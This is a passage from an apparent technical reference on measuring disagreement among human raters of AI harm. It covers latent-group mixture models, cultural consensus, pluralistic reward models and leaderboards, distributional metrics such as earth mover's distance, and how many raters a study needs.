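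A rater with three unsafe votes then belongs to the strict group with probability 0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. The probability is 0.60 with two unsafe votes, 0.40 with one and 0.23 with none. These probabilities add up to 500 strict raters, who cast 1,500 votes, so the strict group's new chance is

(365 × 0.77 × 3 + 135 × 0.60 × 2 + 135 × 0.40 × 1) ÷ 1,500 = 0.71.

| Round | Strict group's chance | Lenient group's chance | Probability that a rater with three unsafe votes is strict |
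|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.999 |

For ratings from 1 to 5, the model estimates what share of each latent group would choose each point, and the team can report a median for each group.

The result can depend on the starting guess. If the analyst had begun with 0.5 for both groups, every rater would have had a 50% chance of belonging to each, the second step would have returned 0.5 again, and the procedure would have stopped without finding the groups. EM can also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Analysts therefore run it from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If several very different groupings fit almost equally well, the data don't support choosing one of them. Analysts can also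 fit the model separately to two halves of the items and check whether the same people end up together.

### Does a single answer key fit?

Before looking for several groups, a team can test whether one set of answers fits everyone. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced for anthropology in 1986, assumes that people who know a shared culture well will agree with one another, even when the researcher doesn't know the answers. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) describes a version for survey answers. The method first calculates the correlation between every pair of respondents across all the questions. The eigenvalues of the resulting table measure how much of the agreement follows one common pattern, how much follows a second, and so on. Each respondent's competence score measures how closely their answers follow the first pattern,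 and the answer key is an average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence.

A common rule accepts a single answer key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. The following calculation, made for this reference, tests the rule on 20 raters whose answers correlate at 0.5 with those of others in their own group.

| Raters in each group | Correlation between groups | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
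|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (one group) | 10.5 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 16 and 4 | 0 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

In the last row, a fifth of the raters share an answer key that has nothing in common with everyone else's. The data still pass, so the rule gives a minority little protection.

The rule can also fail in the other direction. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports the ratio for eight sets of answers. Two of the three sets about the capitals of American states fell short, at 2.62 and 2.76, although each state has only one capital. A low ratio can simply mean that many people don't know the answers.

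A more serious problem is that Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence drops the minus sign from each person's score, so someone who answers the opposite of the consensus counts as highly competent. If two equal camps gave exactly opposite answers, the first pattern would explain all the agreement, everyone would receive the top score, and the answer key would be the midpoint between the camps. Their survey data may contain few people who answer against the consensus, but ratings of disputed content could contain many. A team should check the signs of the scores before trusting the answer key.

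Newer versions allow several answer keys. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes one such model, which also gives each respondent two response biases. One shifts all of a person's answers up or down the scale, and the other stretches or squeezes them. Two raters who differ only in these biases can then share an answer key. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) applies this approach to attitudes towards AI.

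### Grouping raters by how often they agree

Belay and colleagues use a simpler method that needs only anonymous rater IDs. For each pair of raters, they calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, on the items both have labelled. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups raters who agree with one another into clusters. The raters in each cluster vote on the label of each item, and a classifier learns each cluster's labels separately. The final answer is a majority vote over the labels predicted for the clusters.

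The study covers sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. It describes 40 datasets, but clustering raters was possible in only 15, because in many of the others the same three to five people had labelled everything. One version trains a shared network with a separate output for each cluster, and its macro-F1 averages 64.1 across the 15 datasets. The same network with an output for each rater averages 57.2, and a classifier trained on the majority label averages 52.7. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

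Part of clustering's advantage over majority labels comes from failed baselines. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the majority classifier scored 23.5. A program that labelled every text "negative", the most common label, would score about 23.7. The baselines for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment (26.5) and English hate speech (47.4) also match a program that always gives the most common label. These three classifiers had apparently learned almost nothing. Without these three datasets, the gain from clustering falls from 11.4 points to 5.8.

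It is also unclear whether the clusters represent perspectives. Belay and colleagues explain that some raters had labelled too little to train a useful classifier, and that clustering gave each classifier more data. In the Nigerian Pidgin set, one of the 11 raters supplied 46.3% of the labels and another 3.9%. Randomly chosen clusters would also have more data than individual raters, but the study doesn't test them. It scores classifiers against majority labels, so one that accurately reproduced a minority's view would score lower for doing so. The number of clusters, three or five, depends on how many people labelled each item, not on how many views there were. The results are evidence that clustering can help train a classifier, but not that raters in each language hold as many distinct views as there are clusters.

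### Mixtures in preference learning

Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. A single reward model averages over groups. If 70% of people prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the rest prefer it with probability 0.1, the model learns a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which describes neither group.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used EM to learn a separate reward model for each latent group. They then trained the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group was worst off. In their demonstration with film reviews, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A language model trained on a single reward produced very positive text but did not meet the minority's preference for brevity. The researchers built these groups themselves, so the demonstration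 shows what happens if such groups exist but does not measure how common they are among real raters.

Later work has varied this approach. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one method minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is how far a group's result falls short of the best it could have had. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) both use procedures that assign each person to a single cluster and then update the clusters' preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores an alternative to fixed groups, in which a model infers a new person's preferences from a few of their choices.

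Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weight of each group change with the prompt. The probability that answer a beats answer b on prompt x is

P(a beats b | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(x, a) − rₖ(x, b)),

where rₖ is the reward model of group k, wₖ(x) is the weight of that group for this prompt, and σ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Such a model can express that people agree about programming answers but divide over poems.

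However, the latent groups in *MiCRo* are groups of votes, and one person's votes can fall into several of them. For two of their training sets, Shen and colleagues converted ratings of separate qualities of the same answers into preferences and mixed them, so a group there may represent a criterion such as brevity rather than a community. They also fix the number of groups in advance and add a penalty that pushes the group weights towards equality. A weight of 30% is therefore not an estimate that 30% of people hold a view.

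Pairwise votes that can't be linked to individual people also can't always show whether a large group ranks the top models last. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations that vote on six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten different rankings, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models gets the same vote shares in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks a, b and c on top in both. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but they are the three worst choices for 40% of people in the first.

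Haghtalab and colleagues propose a leaderboard on which no more than roughly 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the top k to every model in the top k. In the first population, 40% of people, more than one third, prefer f to all of a, b and c, so f should move up. The method needs several votes from each user. In a simulation based on Arena data, the ordinary ranking broke this rule for the top four or five models when users within a group had similar tastes, but not when their tastes varied widely. The researchers assumed that the simulated users clustered by prompt category, so it remains unknown how often real leaderboards break the rule.

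### Five rankings for Arena's votes

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, from May 2026, makes a much stronger claim about real users. It analyses 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. The researchers fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking and 388 narrower ones, each to at least 50 votes that shared a language, a language family, a task such as coding, or a combination of these.

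They then counted how many decisive votes each ranking "covers". A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain probability of winning. At a threshold that appears to be 65%, the global ranking covered 21% of the votes. A set of five rankings covered over 96%, counting a vote if any of the five covered it. The researchers built this set by repeatedly adding the ranking that covered the most votes not yet covered. They conclude that the vast majority of users belong to one of five "preference clusters", and that global rankings conceal groups with coherent but conflicting opinions.

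Coin tosses could match the 96% figure. Suppose each of five rankings picks the winner of every pair by coin toss and is always confident. The chance that all five are wrong about a vote is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, so together they cover 97% of the votes. Two rankings can cover every vote if one has large gaps between its models and the other is its exact reverse, because one of them is always confidently right. High coverage therefore shows that the rankings are confident and disagree with one another, but not that any of them describes a group of people.

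The rankings selected at the 65% threshold fit this explanation. They come from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge. The study counts any vote that matches a ranking, whatever its language, so a ranking of Romanian answers can represent voters who wrote in English. That would be odd if language shaped people's preferences as strongly as the study suggests.

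Small samples can easily produce rankings that predict near-certain wins. A Bradley-Terry ranking of 52 models has 51 free scores, so a group with 50 votes has more scores to estimate than votes. If a model won all of its few battles, its best-fitting score is infinite. The study reports that scores within languages were about a hundred times more spread out than in the global ranking, where the best and worst models were 277 points apart. That implies a gap of almost 28,000 points, on a scale where a lead of 2,000 means a 99% chance of winning. Real preferences are unlikely to be that certain. The researchers also evaluated each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so a ranking could do well by fitting chance patterns in those votes.

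The spread was widest for groups defined by language, language family, or either combined with a task. Rankings for tasks alone looked much like the global one. The researchers infer that language matters more than task, but differences in sample size could produce the same pattern. They sorted the prompts into only ten tasks, averaging at least 8,900 votes each, while a combination such as creativity prompts in Dutch may have very few.

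The study includes random groups of votes as a baseline, and they have a smaller spread than the language groups. This would be good evidence if both kinds of group had the same number of votes, but the study doesn't give the size of the random groups. It also leaves them out of the coverage test, so we can't tell whether five rankings from random groups would also have covered 96%.

The researchers also found that 72% of decisive votes "cancel", meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair of models offsets them. The abstract gives the figure as nearly two-thirds. Votes can cancel without there being groups with conflicting tastes. If a pair of models splits 100 votes 55 to 45, 90 of them cancel, even if every voter has the same 55% chance of preferring the first model. Arena also tends to pair models of similar strength, which the researchers acknowledge. The 52 models form 1,326 possible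 pairs, with an average of about 67 decisive votes per pair. By a calculation made for this reference, about 90% of the votes would cancel if everyone voted at random and the votes were spread evenly over the pairs. The observed 72% is therefore a sign of some shared preference.

The claim that the top 50 models are nearly indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 0.53, applies to the public leaderboard in May 2026, where 50 points separated first place from 50th. In the study's own ranking, the gap was 268 points, which its formula converts to a win probability of about 0.66.

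Finally, the study selects small sets of models and reports that six well-chosen ones satisfy twice as many voters as the top six overall. Each voter compared only two models, so the researchers used the same group rankings to infer what that voter would think of the other 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of votes in one list and 16.2% in another. The measure apparently changes with the rankings used to calculate it, so the comparison between lists is unreliable.

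None of this shows that a single ranking suits everyone. Grok-4, one of the global top five, came last among the 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa, and such differences could be real. A fairer test would fit a ranking to some of each language's votes, use it to predict the rest, and compare its accuracy with that of the global ranking and of rankings fitted to random groups of the same size. Partial pooling would prevent extreme scores based on only 50 votes. But the data do not identify voters, so, as the researchers acknowledge, no analysis of them can distinguish disagreement between people from one person changing their mind.

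### Choosing the number of groups

Adding a group to a mixture model never makes the best possible fit worse, so fit alone can't determine the number of groups. A common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes every extra parameter. If 200 raters vote "safe" or "unsafe" on 40 items, another group adds 41 parameters, one for its size and one for each item. The group is worth adding under this criterion only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 41 × ln(200) ÷ 2, or about 109. Analysts can also hide some of each rater's votes, fit models with different numbers of groups to the rest, and see which model best predicts the hidden votes.

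Even a model that passes these tests may describe groups that don't exist. Clustering methods return groups from almost any data, including weak groups like the country clusters in the severity survey. A two-group model fits the votes of the 1,000 raters in the EM example perfectly, but a model without groups can fit them equally well. Suppose strictness varies continuously, with many people near each extreme and others at every level in between. A beta distribution with both parameters at about 0.28 has this shape, and it predicts exactly the same counts for three items. With a fourth item, it predicts that 33.6% of people would vote "unsafe" on all four, compared with 32.8% under the two-group model. A team would need thousands of raters, or many more items, to tell the two models apart.

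The distinction matters if the team plans to build a separate product for each group, because many users would fall between the groups. It may not matter if the team only wants to know that opinions vary widely.

### Strictness, care and values

A latent group is only a set of raters with similar answers, and their answers may be similar for reasons unrelated to values. A mixture model often separates raters by strictness first because strictness affects every item. Two latent groups may therefore rank all the items in the same order and differ only in strictness or scale use.

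If a model includes a strictness term for each rater, the groups it finds can reflect differences other than strictness. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) estimates habits such as response style and consistency for each rater, then measures how well two raters agree after adjusting for them. Grouping raters by this adjusted agreement would be less likely to separate strict raters from lenient ones. But the adjustment, like standardising each rater's scores, could also remove a real difference between raters.

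Latent groups can also reflect how carefully people answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses EM to separate attentive users from casual ones, whose choices reveal less about which answer is better. A team that mistook casual users for a cultural minority could train a chatbot to satisfy preferences those users don't have. Repeating questions helps, because people with unusual values should give the same answer again and careless people often won't. Interviewing a few members of each group would help too.

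If the team also knows its raters' countries, it can check whether the latent groups match those countries. Suppose the strict group from the first example, whose members have a 0.9 chance of voting "unsafe", makes up 60% of raters in country A and 40% in country B. Everyone else is lenient and has a 0.1 chance. On a disputed item, 58% of raters in A and 42% in B would vote "unsafe". A table by country would show a gap of 16 percentage points, although the gap between the latent groups is 80 points and exists within both countries.

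## Scoring against the whole distribution of ratings

Country tables and mixture models both sort raters into groups. A team can instead keep each item's label distribution, the share of raters who chose each point on the scale, without knowing anything about the raters. Distributional evaluation scores an AI judge against this distribution. If 60% of raters call a response harmless and 40% call it very harmful, a good judge should predict that split, and it loses points if it puts all its probability on either answer.

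Common measures reward confidence in the majority label over matching the whole distribution of ratings. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, gives the example of raters who split 62%, 25% and 13% over three labels. A standard calibration test compares a classifier's confidence with the majority label, so a classifier that reproduces this split exactly, giving the top label a probability of 62%, counts as underconfident.

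### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Let pₖ be the share of raters who chose point k of the scale, and qₖ the share that a judge predicted.

Entropy describes how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Entropy is 0 when all raters agree, 1 when they split evenly between two points, and 2.32 when they spread evenly over five. It doesn't depend on where the points lie on the scale, so an even split between 2 and 3 has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 5.

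Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a prediction fits the raters' answers:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ qₖ).

It is 0 only for a perfect match. If even one rater chooses a point that the judge gave no probability, it is infinite.

The Brier score adds up squared errors:

Brier = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)².

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a "soft" version of the score, which compares a forecast with the share of raters who chose each answer. The standard version compares the forecast with one correct answer.

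Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, treats the ratings as piles of earth along the scale. It is the least work that turns one distribution into the other, where work is *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025)'s term for the amount moved times the distance. On a scale of K points,

EMD(p, q) = |F_p(1) − F_q(1)| + … + |F_p(K − 1) − F_q(K − 1)|,

where F(k) is the share of ratings at k or lower.

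In the invented example below, most raters rate a response 4 (very harmful). Judge X predicts that most people will choose 3, and judge Y predicts that most will choose 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Entropy | KL | Brier | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 1.77 | | | |
| Judge X | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Judge Y | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

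Y's mistake is clearly worse, but only earth mover's distance reflects this. The other measures ignore the order of the five points, which is the main reason to prefer earth mover's distance for harm scales. Its weakness is that, like the mean, it treats all steps as equal. A team that thinks the step from 3 to 4 matters more can give that step more weight.

The same distance can compare two chatbots. Suppose all raters give chatbot M's answer a 2, while 75% give chatbot N's answer a 1 and the rest give it a 5. Both answers have a mean of 2, and N's has the lower median. The earth mover's distance between them is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, which is large but doesn't show which answer is better. That depends on how much the company cares about the quarter of raters who found N's answer extremely harmful.

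Teams should compare distributions item by item and then average the distances. If they pool the ratings of all items first, a chatbot that gives harmless answers half the time and terrible ones the other half can look the same as a chatbot that divides raters with every answer.

### The item that everyone rates 3

Suppose all raters give one item a 3, while half give another item a 1 and the other half give it a 5. Both items have a mean and a median of 3. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because turning the first into the second requires moving half of the ratings down two points and half up two.

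A judge that is certain of a 3 on the split item gets a perfect score against the mean or the median, but its earth mover's distance from the raters' distribution is 2 points. A judge that is certain of a 1 is also 2 points away, because half of its predicted ratings would have to move from 1 to 5. Every score on the scale is equally far from these raters' distribution, so no single score summarizes it well.

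The distribution still doesn't show who disagrees. An even split could come from two equally large countries that are each unanimous but disagree with each other, or from two that are each divided in half.

| | Country A | Country B | Total variance | Between countries | Within countries | EMD between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous countries | All choose 1 | All choose 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
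| Divided countries | Half 1, half 5 | Half 1, half 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In both cases, every rating is two points from the mean of 3, so the variance is 4. By the law of total variance, all of that variance is between countries in one case, where raters within each country agree, and within countries in the other, where each country is evenly split. The pooled distributions are identical, so even a judge that predicts them perfectly can't tell the cases apart. A team that wants to know whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable in country B must therefore keep the country labels and compare the countries' distributions.

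### Predicting disagreement in the 2025 shared task

A series of public competitions called Learning with Disagreements tests how well software predicts label distributions on shared datasets. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on the second edition, ranked systems mainly by cross-entropy, which is KL divergence plus the entropy of the raters' own distribution, so even a perfect prediction scores worse on an item that divides raters than on one they agree on. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, dropped cross-entropy for the third edition and used earth mover's distance for ordered scales and Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between shares, for the rest.

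Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the overall winner, Opt-ICL, with a program that always predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better.

| What people judged | Scale | People in the rater pool | Opt-ICL | Most frequent distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Irony, in nine languages | Yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 |
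| Whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 4 | 1.200 | 3.231 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Three labels | 4 | 0.449 | 0.595 |

The rows can't be compared directly because the largest possible distance depends on the scale. That maximum is 5 points for sarcasm and 10 for the paired questions.

The winner's biggest relative gain came on the paired questions, where the same four people rated every item. They also explained their answers in writing, and the leading teams used those explanations. A system could learn these four people's habits, but that would help little in predicting how other people would answer. The gain was much smaller on the irony task, which covered nine languages and hundreds of raters. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people, which a company would need when launching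 a chatbot in a new country.

The three best teams all predicted each rater's answer and then counted the answers to get a distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second by showing a language model examples of each rater's past answers. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal but demographic details hardly mattered. Another team, which trained a smaller model, got its largest gains from raters' nationality and ethnicity. This suggests that nationality helps predict a rater's answers when a system has little other information about the rater, but is a weak substitute for the rater's own past answers.

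### Training AI judges on distributions

AI judges are often far too confident. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, to reproduce the distribution of human labels. Their method mainly minimises the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the human one, with a smaller penalty for missing the most common label.

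On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5, the untrained Qwen judge had a KL divergence of 4.94. Training on the most common rating alone reduced this to 0.74, and training on the full distribution of ratings reduced it to 0.52. The judge's top choice matched the raters' most common rating about 46% of the time after either kind of training. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, distribution training reduced KL divergence from 0.74 to 0.23 while accuracy stayed at 89%.

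The method also makes the judge less sensitive to small errors in the human distributions it is trained on. For each item, it finds a slightly altered version of the human distribution that the judge fits especially badly, and trains the judge on that version. This step accounted for most of the advantage over ordinary training on the summaries. It can't supply the views of people who weren't asked for ratings.

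Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the judge's weights unchanged and add a learned correction to its internal activity at one layer. They report Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Unlike KL divergence, it is never infinite, and with natural logarithms its maximum is 0.83. For a Qwen judge, the average over 14 benchmarks was:

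| Judge | Average distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.565 |
| Best method that adjusts only the judge's output | 0.377 |
| Correction inside the judge | 0.352 |
| Retrained judge | 0.338 |

A distance of 0.352 is less large than it sounds, because the human distributions come from limited numbers of raters and even a perfect judge wouldn't reach zero. For example, if opinion is evenly divided between two answers and three people rate each item, a judge that correctly predicts 50/50 will have an average distance of 0.21 (calculated for this reference).

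For ordered scales, Lyu and colleagues trained the correction with the ranked probability score. This score squares the gaps between cumulative shares, whereas earth mover's distance adds up their absolute sizes. Training with it produced a lower Jensen-Shannon distance than training with cross-entropy in 39 of 42 comparisons, although Jensen-Shannon distance ignores order. Teams that rate harm on a scale should probably use measures that account for order both to train and to test their judges. They would also need harm ratings to train on, since the correction transferred poorly between benchmarks.

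Counting the answers of many different AI judges is a poor way to estimate the spread of human opinion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 judges on material in eight languages of India. On subjective questions, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66% of the agreement among people. Combining the judges' answers brought the result closer to the judges' shared view, not to the human one.

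### One hundred opinions on each prompt

Few harm datasets have enough ratings per item to show a distribution clearly. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exception, the PluriHarms dataset, in which the same 100 people rated all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking.

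To get borderline cases, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, 64% of them from the three middle levels of intended harm. Disagreement was greatest on prompts of medium to high intended harm. One example was a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Selecting for borderline cases makes PluriHarms useful for studying disagreement, but its rate of disagreement can't be used to estimate how often raters would disagree about ordinary chatbot use.

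Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Most disagreement remains unexplained, and some of it is presumably noise.

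Predictions improved when a model was given the person's own ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average. When it received the average ratings of all participants instead, they were off by 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 points with no ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the average, since no single prediction can match people who disagree. But it does show that a person's past ratings help predict their later ones, which would not be true if the disagreement came only from accidental errors.

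All the participants lived in the United States, and all the prompts were in English. PluriHarms therefore can't show how opinion differs between countries, and its distributions are poor targets for a chatbot used in Egypt or Vietnam. Participants rated each prompt by imagining that an AI had given a helpful and accurate reply, so the ratings don't cover harm from a bad reply to an innocent question.

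### How many raters a distribution needs

Most projects collect three to five ratings per item. If opinion is evenly divided between two answers, three raters will all give the same answer a quarter of the time, so a divisive item can look like one that people agree on.

Kohli measured how quickly classifiers improve as the number of raters grows. For the first test, 100 people had judged each of 3,113 pairs of sentences on whether one sentence follows from the other. Kohli trained classifiers on random subsets of these raters, then repeated the test on DICES-990, the Indian and American ratings of chatbot conversations. For each number of raters, the table shows the improvement over majority-label training as a share of the improvement with the full set of raters (100 for the sentence pairs and 58 for the conversations).

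| Raters per item | Sentences, KL | Sentences, entropy | Conversations, KL | Conversations, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

The entropy columns show how well a classifier identifies items that divide people, measured by the correlation between the entropy of its predictions and that of the human ratings. Finding these items takes about 20 to 50 raters per item, compared with about 10 for a low average KL divergence, because entropy depends on the small shares of the ratings, while KL divergence depends mostly on the largest one.

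Most harm projects need at least this many raters. The tasks had two or three unordered labels, and a five-point scale has more shares to estimate. Kohli also used all the raters' answers to decide when to stop training, which a team with ten raters could not do. To estimate a separate distribution for each country, a team needs this many raters in every country.

Classifiers can learn from a few raters per item because the errors partly cancel out over thousands of items. The distribution for any single item is less reliable. Kohli found that the entropy of three raters' answers correlated only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 raters' answers. The correlation was 0.74 with ten raters and 0.85 with 20.

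The best number of ratings per item also depends on whether a team could rate more items instead. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated two models from real ratings. One answered like a fresh sample of raters, and the other had 30% of its answers replaced at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show the first model was better.

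| Ratings drawn from | Matching the most common label | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| *D3CODE* | 10,000 ratings, 100 per item | 1,000 ratings, 60 per item |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 10 per item |

Comparing whole distributions required fewer ratings in total, but usually more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found in simulations that adding raters helped more than adding items when the metric was earth mover's distance.

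However, 1,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only ten items. That was enough in the simulation because the random damage could affect any item. A real chatbot may fail only on questions about drugs or religion, and ten items could easily miss those. Pandita and colleagues also had to draw the same people repeatedly to reach 100 ratings per item. A typical *D3CODE* comment has about 24 raters, so the largest samples counted each of them about four times.

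Small samples also exaggerate the distance between countries, as they do the gap between country averages. If half the people in each of two countries would choose 1 and half would choose 5, the true earth mover's distance between the countries is 0. A calculation made for this reference shows that samples from these countries would differ by an average of 0.98 points with five raters per country, 0.41 with 30 and 0.23 with 100. A team could use a permutation test to estimate how much distance to expect from chance alone in its own data.

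### When the target is wrong

Scoring a judge against the whole distribution of ratings treats raters' mistakes as opinions. In an invented example, 100 raters are shown a pancake recipe that all of them would rate 1 (harmless) on a five-point scale if they read it, but ten of them click at random. On average, 92% of the ratings are then a 1, and each of the other four scores gets 2%. A judge that correctly predicts a 1 from everybody is 0.2 points away from this distribution. It would get a perfect score of 0 if it had learned to imitate the careless clicks.

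One dataset in the 2025 shared task was designed to separate mistakes from real disagreement. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels, then judged whether each combination of label and explanation was valid. The shared task used only the first-round labels, so its target distributions could include labels that the raters later rejected. Deleting unusual ratings would not solve this, because it would also delete minority views.

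The target distribution also changes with recruitment. In the earlier example with medians of 1 in country A and 5 in country B, the earth mover's distance between the countries is 3. When the share of raters from A rises from 50% to 60%, the pooled distribution moves by 10% of that distance, or 0.3 points. It is more stable than the pooled median, which falls by a whole point. But a judge that perfectly predicts a pool with 60% from A will be 0.6 points off when 60% come from B, even if the judge and the opinions in each country stay the same.

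In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a real example of unstable distributions. They found 15 pairs of sentences that appeared in four datasets with different raters. The shares of raters choosing each label were identical in only 2.2% of comparisons between datasets, while the labels had the same order of popularity in 43.3%. The 2.2% figure overstates the disagreement, since exact matches are rare even between groups with the same opinions. If each rater gives one label, the shares are multiples of a quarter with four raters and multiples of a fifth with five, so they match only when both groups are unanimous. A distance between the distributions would be more informative than a count of exact matches.

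The paper recommends comparing rankings of labels as well as exact shares, because rankings are more stable. For harm ratings, rankings would discard too much information. An item that 90% of people rate 1 and 10% rate 5 has the same ranking as one that 55% rate 1 and 45% rate 5. Keeping each rater's country with the rating is more useful, because the team can then recalculate the distribution for any mix of countries.

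## Choosing a report and making a decision

A team can rarely afford to use every method from the previous sections on every item. Trying them all on the same example helps the team choose between them. The example here is the invented response that 100 people in each of two countries rated, with a median of 1 in country A and 5 in country B.

### Four reports on one response

A reader who sees only the pooled median learns that the middle rating is 3, or moderately harmful, but not that raters disagreed.

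The label distribution shows that raters disagree, with 30% choosing 1, 15% choosing 2, 10% choosing 3, 15% choosing 4 and 30% choosing 5. But the reader can't tell from it whether the two countries disagree with each other or raters within each country disagree.

A table by country settles that.

| | Raters | Median | 95% interval for the median | Chose 1 or 2 | Chose 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
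| Country A | 100 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 90% | 0% |
| Country B | 100 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 0% | 90% |

It doesn't show whether B's raters are strict in general or object to this response in particular.

A mixture model can't group raters using a single item. Suppose the same 200 people also rated 40 similar responses, and the model found two latent groups of 110 and 90 people. The larger group contains everyone in A and the ten people in B who gave this response a 3. This grouping shows that a tenth of B's raters usually judge as people in A do, which B's median hides, but it doesn't explain why they do.

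| Report | Data needed | What a reader learns | What stays hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled median | Ratings only | The middle rating for this mix of raters | Any split, and who disagrees | Lowest: many projects buy three to five ratings per item |
| Country table | Each rater's country, and items that all countries rated | Which countries disagree, and by how much | Divisions that follow something other than country | At least six raters per country and preferably 30, which means 600 ratings per item for 20 countries |
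| Mixture model | Rater IDs, and many shared items per rater | Possible groups that nobody asked about | Why members agree, and whether the groups are truly separate | Few extra ratings if people already score many items, but a good deal of analysis |
| Label distribution | Every rating of the item | How divided the raters are | Who disagrees | About 20 to 50 raters per item |

The best choice is usually to report a separate distribution for each country, with its number of raters. Readers can use these to calculate the country medians, the pooled median and the pooled distribution. For 20 countries and a five-point scale, that is 100 percentages per item, so most of them belong in a data file rather than the text.

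### A decision procedure

1. Write down what the score is for and whose opinion it should represent.
2. Have people in every country rate the same items, and store each rating with its item, rater ID and country.
3. Count the raters per country. With fewer than six on an item, don't publish a country median for it. Compare countries only on averages over many items, and even then treat one or two people as one or two people.
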